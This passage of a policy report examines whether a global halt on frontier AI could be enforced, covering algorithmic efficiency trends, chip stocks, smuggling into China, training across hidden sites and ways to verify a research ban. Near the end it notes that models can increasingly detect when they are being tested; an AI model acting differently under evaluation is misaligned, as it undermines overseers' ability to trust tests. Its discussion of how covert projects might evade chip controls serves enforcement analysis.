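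Efficiency measured against an old method can therefore keep rising even if nobody has a new idea. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year. The model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over a plain Transformer doesn't grow. Under a halt, the 63% annual gain would disappear. A covert project already knows about Transformers, so it can't save compute by switching to them again.

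The study's weak point is its extrapolation from small training runs. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 88% applies, and Epoch AI warns that scale dependence could itself change with scale. The total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The study also leaves out post-training and everything discovered since 2023.

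The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs also cannot explain the fastest recent rates. The language models in Scher's comparison, from 2023 to 2025, were already Transformers, yet the compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year. Part of this may come from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from these designs at a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with scale. Data, distillation and post-training would have to explain most of the rest.

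Forethought also argues that if efficiency gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would hold better than MIRI's draft treaty assumes, and banning research would be less necessary. In an earlier version of the MIT study, better methods raised efficiency 21,400-fold along the growing frontier but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, and most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Plan A lets training runs grow while regulators hold back new methods, but larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of that year's training runs, and somebody would soon notice.

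### Slower compute growth, slower research

Sanderson and colleagues also found that the largest advances needed scale. Their small models gained 3.5-fold from three techniques that help at any size: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the Transformer's main calculation. They put the gain from the Transformer itself at 20- to 50-fold. Josephson, who worked on the study, attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances that depend on compute in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under hardware limits. It took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, and performed at least as well. But its most helpful methods work best at large scale, so a project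 with a few dozen chips would gain less from copying them.

Researchers may also need large experiments to recognise a good idea. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, offered little in 2019 tests on small models and became important only as models grew. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments are near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster of that size under inspection.

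Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this dependence as an equation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute that researchers spend on experiments. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of efficiency. They used the model to forecast the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If OpenAI's compute grew as the company projected in 2025, with a slowdown after about 2028, agents would manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.

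The equation can also be solved for a halt that keeps E constant. Efficiency then still rises, but more and more slowly:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate when the halt begins. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been rising 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25. If β is 1, efficiency rises about 7-fold in five years of the halt and 14-fold in ten. At the old pace, it would have risen about 525-fold in five years. If β is 0.5, efficiency rises 17-fold in five years and 53-fold in ten. A halt that took chips away from researchers would reduce E and slow progress further.

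This result assumes that only experimental compute limits research, so extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this strong assumption is open to dispute. They checked that task length rises with training compute in the same way across two families of models. That supports the forecast, but it doesn't show that experiments are what limits the discovery of new methods.

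An older version of the same dispute appears in the comments on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 LessWrong post. One commenter argues that people would not have made most of the algorithmic discoveries if computing had never become cheaper, because researchers needed cheap hardware for the trial and error that led to the methods that papers report. If chips had stopped improving in 2011, leaving researchers with 3-gigabyte graphics cards, the commenter doubts that they would have reached GPT-4 even at half the speed. Another commenter replies that improving software takes many small runs instead of one large one, and that most proposed limits on GPUs would not restrict small runs.

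### What small experiments have found

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how small those runs could be. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited either to eight H100s or to the total compute used to train GPT-2. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own 16 H100s without inspection. Nine of the innovations took almost no training compute because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, though some needed a lot of hardware for testing. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

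The Transformer is on Barnett's list too. Its inventors used a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100, so the innovation with the largest scale-dependent gain took little compute to discover. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, so nobody needed a much larger run to see that it worked. The correction to the balance of model size and data was harder to find. One explanation in Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, is that it came late because it took a whole series of massive training runs to reveal the mistake.

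Barnett's count gives a small software trick the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the efficiency gain. It also leaves out failed experiments and, in many cases, the later work of testing an idea at scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that people in the industry often see ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly. A covert project would have trouble sorting good ideas from bad ones without using much of its hardware. But the people who developed these innovations had little reason to save compute, whereas researchers under a compute cap would design smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

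The average compute used in these experiments has also risen about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that used almost none. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a training run, and about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have blocked only half of past discoveries could then block most new ones. But the trend partly reflects how much hardware researchers had, so it may overstate how much they needed.

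### NanoGPT and nanochat

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can on one machine with eight H100s, and they publish their code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) classified all 77 records with the help of an AI model. One record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. A covert project could easily hide that much hardware and might make similar discoveries.

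But most of the improvement came from other people's research. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and techniques they adapted added another factor of 3. Ideas invented in the contest added a factor of only 1.6. The contestants became more inventive as they ran out of techniques to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a new idea, compared with a third of those since. A covert project would also start with a large stock of published methods, but under a research ban it would find fewer new ones to borrow.

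Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* treats the contest's starting point as roughly equal to the methods of 2019. On that view, the contestants made seven years of progress in 22 months, and efficiency rose only about 1.6-fold a year over those seven years. The contest rules fix the training data, and accounting for better data raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year. The gains were similar in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although the contest's founder has said some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

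Karpathy's nanochat, the $73 project that matches the $43,000 GPT-2, includes many improvements from the speedrun. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | What would happen to it under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | A covert project benefits only if it can get newer chips |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Small experiments could still add to it |
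| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 | It could improve until the chips are fully used |
| Better training data | 8 | People could still filter public text and use existing models to write more |

Excluding the hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausibility check and says he has no experience of training language models. His point about tuned software is more secure, because engineers can't keep a chip busy more than 100% of the time or store a number in less than one bit. These savings must therefore run out if the hardware stays the same. Commercial developers can find new savings of this kind each time they buy new chips, but a covert project with a fixed stock could not.

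These rates of around twofold a year are well below the tenfold a year that seemed plausible for models near the frontier. They leave out gains from post-training, so they probably understate what a covert project could achieve. Still, they make it less likely that such a project could sustain tenfold yearly gains through better training methods alone.

### Better data

Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown, and Patel and Han also found that better data had saved more compute than better model designs. When they measured the two together, the total gain was 1.57-fold a year, less than the product of the separate gains. Most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, so there is a limit to how much more filtering can gain.

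Filtering may also help less as models grow. A small model has limited capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave too little data to train it on. Forethought cites a paper that found that not filtering at all worked best once there was enough compute. If this is right, filtering is one of the few improvements that would help a covert project more than the original frontier developer, because the covert project would be training with less compute.

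Developers can also buy or create new data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes even the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because it works only if a model already succeeds at a task some of the time, and until recently models had not learned enough from their earlier training to do so. Epoch AI mentions that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A halt would remove much of the reason for this spending. A covert project could pay its own experts, but buying data on that scale would be hard to hide.

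### Distillation without a moving frontier

Distillation lets a follower replace some of this human work with the outputs of a stronger model, but the saving may be mostly a one-time drop. Only the first developer to reach a capability has to do so without a model at that level to distill from. The compute needed can therefore fall sharply soon after a capability appears without falling as fast again the next year. Many of Scher's lines cover a year or less, so they may partly reflect this drop.

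A covert project would have the same advantage at the start of a halt. It could still learn from the best existing models, because both MIRI's draft and Plan A let companies keep selling access to them. Some models' parameters are already public, so the project could use those without going through a company. It might therefore catch up quickly in the first year or two.

After that, the lack of better teachers would begin to matter. The project would gain less from its teacher model as it approached the frozen frontier, and simple copying won't take it any further. Even DistilBERT never quite matched BERT, the model it was trained to imitate. The project would have to pass the frontier by other means, such as reinforcement learning or a larger training run.

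A frozen teacher model could still give somewhat better answers with more time to think. According to Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), some models now keep getting better as they think for longer, far beyond the most computation they used on a single task in training. A project could let such a model work on a hard problem for days, check the answer, and train a new model to reach that answer quickly. Repeating this would produce better training data than the teacher's ordinary answers, at least in fields like mathematics and programming where answers are easy to check. It would also use a lot of the project's scarce chips.

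It isn't clear how much of past catch-up came from distillation. Including distilled models hardly changed the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI notes that other studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude them. Those exclusions may have been incomplete, because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used another model's outputs. If distillation contributed little, a covert project would not slow much when distillation became less effective.

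### AI systems as researchers

People might also use existing models to find better training methods. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as researchers and investors left the field. But he also expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a halt begins. Anyone with a copy of such a model and the chips to run it could replace some of the people who had left.

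METR (2026) tested how well models could do this by having them work alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. It estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human expert would achieve as much for the same money. Below that budget, the model is better value. Human contestants needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement beyond random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimated their horizons at no more than about $3,000, enough to pay a person to make training about 1.2% faster.

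In most of these runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less computing, but the figure suggests that a covert project would run short of chips for experiments before AI researchers. If so, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute limits research would be roughly right, at least for this kind of work.

With more hardware, AI agents have already beaten the human record in a related contest. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps. They ran about 10,000 experiments, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Sixteen of these chips could do the same work in about five weeks. Each run was tiny, so a cap on the size of individual training runs would not have affected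 them.

A halt that began now would start with stronger models than the ones METR tested, and models whose parameters have already been released couldn't be recalled. Prime Intellect later had many models start from an ordinary version of the training script, at a time when the best claimed result was 2,600 steps. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap and came eighteenth. Kimi K2.7, whose parameters anyone can download, closed 7.2%. The covert project would have had a research assistant almost as good as GPT-5.5 at this task, without needing anyone's permission. In Bansal (2026), *Karpathy’s Autoresearch*, agents made 110 changes to nanochat's code in 12 hours and lowered its loss without slowing training.

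Without a halt, AI research could form a loop in which a model finds better methods, developers use them to train a better model, and the new model finds more. A halt breaks this loop for everyone who obeys it, because they can't train the better model. A covert project could keep the loop going on a small scale, and researchers disagree about whether it would speed up. According to Epoch AI, scale-dependent innovations suggest that software can't improve quickly for long unless training compute grows too, but the evidence for this is weak, and automated researchers might find ways around the limit. A lack of data could also slow the loop, though in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought doubts that it would stop the loop. Patel and Han quote the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up the search for better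 data in particular, since they can try different datasets and see which works best.

If a model released before the halt could do the work of a leading laboratory's research staff, the slow rates from small-scale experiments would be a poor guide to progress after the halt. A project with enough chips could run thousands of copies of the model. But it would have to divide those chips between running the copies, testing their ideas and training the next model, and it would have far fewer chips than a leading laboratory has for the same work.

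### A method that needs little compute

All of this assumes that a covert project would build the same kind of AI as today's laboratories. Byrnes, whose warning a critic of Plan A quoted, expects that a successor to language models will learn without large collections of human data and need very little compute. If he is right, the measured rates are of little use for predicting how long a halt would last, because the compute needed could fall by many orders of magnitude at once.

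Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, better learning algorithms have improved the training efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as a sign that once people have a workable approach, they soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. For language models, that would help a halt last, since few large efficiency gains would be left to find. But it would also make a new approach more dangerous, because its discoverers might need only a short time to make it efficient.

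Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that progress has come in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements. A halt might therefore appear to work for years and then fail because of a single discovery. Such a discovery can require very little hardware, as the Transformer did, though the Transformer most benefited developers who had much more.

Commercial laboratories have had good reason to choose methods that work well on very large clusters. Fewer people would work on AI under a research ban, but those who continued in secret would have the strongest reason to find an approach the caps don't cover.

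## How much computing power would stay outside a halt

A covert project's progress with a more efficient method would depend on the chips it had. It might have some that inspectors missed when the halt began, and it might later get others from smugglers or from factories outside the agreement. The later chips could be better, since a dollar buys more computing speed every year.

### How fast chips get cheaper

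Hardware price-performance has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Growth has been faster recently. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that a dollar bought 49% more speed each year between early 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% range 36% to 66%). Most of the rise came with one generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell. Speed per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data with one such switch are little evidence of a long-run trend.

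Chipmakers achieve these gains by fitting more transistors into the same area, arranging them better for AI calculations, and letting chips work with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits used to store a number roughly doubles a chip's speed. The usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so lower precision can add little more speed. The 49% figure excludes gains from lower precision because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with.

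Part of a chip's price is the designer's profit. By the same measure, Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the cost used for Google's chip is what Google pays its suppliers, while the cost used for Nvidia's is what customers pay. A government with its own chip designers and factories could also avoid paying a designer's profit, though this would be a one-time saving.

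Over one year, better chips matter much less than better methods. Over ten years, the comparison depends on how much a halt slows research. The last row of this table uses Whitfill and colleagues' equation for a halt that freezes experimental compute, with β set to 1.

| Source of improvement | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, long-run trend | 1.3-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
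| Chips, trend since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 7-fold | 54-fold |
| Methods, at threefold a year | 3-fold | 243-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Methods, with experiments frozen | 2.3-fold | 7-fold | 14-fold |

Rounding the long-run trend to 1.3-fold a year gives 14-fold over ten years instead of 16-fold. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a gain of that size from chips hardly matters. But if a halt slows research as much as the last row suggests, chips would contribute as much as methods, and together they would give more than 200-fold. In that case, a halt that restricted research but not chips would address only about half of the problem.

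A covert project would benefit from hardware improvements only through chips it acquired after the halt began. If governments stopped AI chip production, most of the improvement would stop too, because it comes from new generations of chips that companies develop in the hope of selling millions. However, the same manufacturers also make chips for phones, cars and games consoles, so their production methods would probably keep improving, and anyone who later designed an AI chip could use those methods.

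### The world's stock of AI chips

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Chips differ so much in power that H100-equivalents are a better measure than a count of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Ben Cottier, estimates the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026.

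Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and according to its *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At either rate, the stock would have reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of November 2026. This extrapolation is uncertain because most of the sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they don't subtract chips that have worn out.

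AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents of capacity, close to 4% of the estimated world total.

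Plan A estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare to inspectors, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. No public count has confirmed this figure. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite images and building permits to locate an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Governments could locate much more because they can demand companies' sales and property records. But even if the 99% figure is right, the remaining 1% is about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in the world had only 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

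These counts cover only chips made specifically for AI. People also own a great many personal computers, and MIRI estimates that most of them have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity. At the speed MIRI assumes for its 16-chip threshold, one such computer would need roughly one to three years to perform 10^22 operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow without permission. If it had enough memory, it would need three to ten days to repeat Karpathy's GPT-2 run, which took eight H100s three hours.

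Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can already use fairly capable models on consumer hardware, outside any controls. Consumer hardware would become a serious way to train dangerous models only if training came to need far less compute, or if thousands of owners could combine their machines efficiently.

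### A narrow supply chain

Governments can hope to control AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips except Huawei's, mostly in Taiwan. It adds high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In late 2025, a shortage of this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production. TSMC also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

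A researcher can explain a training method to a thousand people at almost no cost, but a thousand more H100s have to be made in a factory, and each cost about $26,000 in 2025. A UN brief on verification (2025) gives two reasons for monitoring compute: frontier AI requires it, and large-scale development is detectable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, as in MIRI's draft treaty, count the chips at declared sites, and install security cameras to make sure that none left. These inspections could start immediately, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A less intrusive method is to build chips whose location can be roughly verified by how quickly they respond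 to signals from servers around the world. Each chip would be identified by a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Existing chips would need an extra processor for this method to work.

Tracking from the factory would cover most of the world's stock surprisingly soon. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest year make up 60% of everything ever sold, and those sold in the latest two years make up 84%:

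1 − 1/2.5² = 0.84

Governments that began registering new chips two years before a halt would have to search for only the remaining 16%, many of them old or no longer working. If they began on the day of the halt, they would have to find all 40 million H100-equivalents through sales records and inspections.

Stopping chip production would also prevent a covert project from replacing its chips as they failed. Experts disagree about how long AI chips last, so it is unclear how soon this would hurt the project. Developers have typically stopped using a leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release, but mainly because better chips were available. In a halt without new chips, old ones would stay useful until they broke.

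### Smuggling

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can escape a government's tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

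Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as missing or diverted, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of these come from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. After adjusting for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and undetected smuggling, Epoch AI got a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and got about 700,000.

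The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about activity that people try to conceal. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. It based the central guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. The estimate from sellers uses part of the method from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so it isn't fully independent of earlier work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Server listings that gave the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips each, though a listing doesn't prove that the seller had them.

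Smuggling under export controls is easier than it would be under a halt. The United States was trying to keep chips out of one country while companies sold them freely in most others, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China. Under a halt that included China, both governments would be looking for missing chips. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, and a secret project would have to gather enough of them under one organisation. Still, the amount grew from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, despite American efforts to stop it. These chips are already in China, and inspectors would need Chinese officials' help to find them and include them in an inventory.

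### Production outside the main supply chain

Huawei is the only one of the five large designers with a separate manufacturing chain, which it developed after American controls cut it off from TSMC. Its Ascend chips made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's production provides 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was arguing for stricter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work. But a comparison of data centres also suggests a large gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated capacity of around 100,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

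China's main difficulties are that it can't buy EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. It has partly got around its shortage of factories. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from TSMC. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that gaps in the rules on servicing let Chinese factories maintain restricted machines they already have. Governments could make those machines harder to keep working by closing the gaps.

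Even a small share of world production is a lot of chips. If the world's stock grows by about 25 million H100-equivalents during 2026 and Nvidia supplies two-thirds of that, 4% of Nvidia's output is between 600,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A halt without China would therefore leave a growing source of chips outside the controls. If China joined, inspectors would have to watch its factories as closely as TSMC's, because a secret production line could keep supplying a covert project long after the inspectors had finished counting existing chips.

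ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Much of this is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. A halt could quickly cut off that access, which would leave China with considerably less than the total for a secret project.

### What a covert project could divert

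The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competently run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. The team expects the diversion to happen early, before inspectors have complete records of where existing chips are. It thinks an American project could divert about as much, but has studied that case less closely. It also thinks it is possible that neither government would seriously try.

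In the branch of the AI 2040 scenario where China does try, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development. That total is plausible, since it requires the stock to slightly more than double each year from its late 2026 level. But the project's share of it is 0.25%, half of the team's median share. The project's share would match the median if it set its chips aside about a year earlier, when the world stock was half as large.

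| Share outside the controls | Where the share comes from | Of 40 million (late 2026) | Of 200 million (scenario, 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Covert project in the scenario | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.5% | Team's median estimate | 200,000 | 1 million |
| 1.5% | Chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 3% | Share smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 1.2 million | 6 million |

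The share smuggled into China is six times the team's median estimate of 0.5%, which suggests that the estimate may be optimistic. The comparison is imperfect, because smugglers had years to work under much weaker controls. But an inventory would have to be very accurate to rule out a diversion of 0.5%, and outside estimates of chip sales are far too imprecise for that. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records and would have to distinguish diverted chips from those that had broken or been thrown away.

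The table also shows that a later halt would require a more complete count. To keep the missing compute below 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of the stock in late 2026 and 99.95% of the scenario's stock in 2029. New chips would make this harder only if governments failed to register them at the factory. Plan A's large build-out during the slowdown therefore depends on good records from the first day, since even a tiny error rate in a much larger stock would leave a lot of compute unaccounted for.

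Plan A concludes that a covert project would progress slowly, because it would have only about a two-hundredth of the compute that others use for AI research. It might still carry out one very large training run. At the speed MIRI assumes for a 16-chip cluster, its 500,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. The largest training runs had probably passed that size by early 2026. If they kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 10^28 operations by early 2029, and the covert project would need most of a year for one run of that size. With its chips occupied for that long, the project would have trouble discovering new methods, though it could train a large model with the ones it already had.

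### Training across many sites

Half a million H100-equivalents in one place would be hard to hide. If they were older chips, each matching an H100's performance, the site would draw up to a gigawatt of electricity, assuming about 1,000 watts per chip and the same again for cooling and other equipment. Newer chips would need less, since the work leading chips do per watt grows by about 40% each year. How much a government can learn by looking for large sites depends on whether chips spread across many smaller sites can train a model together.

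In ordinary training, each chip processes part of the data, and after every step the chips combine the adjustments they have calculated for the model's parameters. This requires very fast connections, because otherwise the chips spend most of their time waiting. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train by itself for many steps before the sites combine their results, but the model then usually learns a little less from the same amount of compute.

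If the frontier is a little above 10^26 operations, the decentralized run that Alexander cites, at 0.1% of frontier scale, used around 10^23. That is ten times what MIRI's draft would let anyone use without permission, but a tenth of its cap. Such projects usually combine hardware from different owners over the ordinary internet, so this run is a poor guide to what a government could do. A company with its own fast lines can train much larger models, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of 2023, across several data centres. A state could also build fast links between its sites, but this would be another large project that inspectors might discover.

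Even moderately efficient training across sites would weaken any rule that applies only to large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of sites with about 5,000 chips each, which could together carry out a large training run though none would look capable of it alone. Developers have had little reason to work this way while they could legally build huge data centres, so the small scale of past attempts may partly reflect a lack of interest. Under a halt, a project that broke the rules would have a strong reason to improve the technique. The possibility of training across sites is another reason to track the chips themselves, as both MIRI and Plan A propose.

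Inspectors could also limit the connections of the chips they know about. Under one proposal, groups of 128 chips would have fast links among themselves but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of a model's answers, so companies could keep serving customers, but it couldn't carry the constant stream of adjustments needed to train a model efficiently across groups. The equipment would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to read a company's code. But they could install it only on chips they had already found, and they would have to make the limit stricter if new training methods needed less communication.

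## Whether limits on AI research could be enforced

Even if governments had a complete inventory of the world's chips, researchers could still look for ways to do more with them. To slow algorithmic progress, governments would have to control what researchers work on and convince each other that they were doing so. Scher lists 28 measures that could help one country check whether another is enforcing a ban on frontier AI research. The list does not specify which research the ban should cover.

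A state might violate limits on AI research by running a secret project with excellent security and its own hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has more expertise than almost anyone, but normally obeys the law. Academics and small groups might carry on out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

### Ways to check a research ban

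Eight of the measures target covert projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors because their legal work is close to the forbidden kind. Five are for checking how owners use declared chips, and three are meant to prevent the creation or spread of AI systems, methods and data that would help someone break the ban.

Whistleblower rewards are among the most promising ways to enforce limits on AI research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for people who report secret AI projects, with asylum for them and their families. A secret state project pays no fines, so other governments would have to fund the rewards.

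Declared organisations could have resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because both permitted and forbidden work consist largely of writing code. Scher therefore proposes that an AI system read the code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

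These organisations could also have to submit their results to a reviewer before publishing them. The review would catch researchers who had done prohibited work by accident and keep their results from spreading, but it would not affect a group that never intended to publish.

Inspectors could also try to stop people from using a forbidden discovery at scale. Suppose a group finds a better training method on a small hidden cluster. It needs a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would be monitoring most of those. They would review the code for each training run and reject any relevant method that was unknown when the halt began, so the group could use its discovery only on chips that inspectors had missed. This would only slightly hinder a project with 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the share of the late 2026 stock that such a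 project would have.

Governments could start soon with whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They could also require several employees of each company to sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, although Scher doubts that this would stop a competent cheater. Most checks on chip use need more research and development before they can be used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise reported in 2024 that most of the methods it covered were still years from use.

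Training data is especially hard to check. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data went into a model, but these aren't ready, and inspectors would still need a rule for telling a forbidden improvement from ordinary editing. This is a serious gap because better data has been one of the largest sources of efficiency gains. Tests of finished models might reveal progress that inspectors had missed, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Nobody can predict exactly how capable a model should be from its compute and data either, so a surprising score could only justify further inspection.

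### What would make enforcement easier

Few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues collected rough figures for how many people governments might have to watch, depending on how widely they cast the net:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
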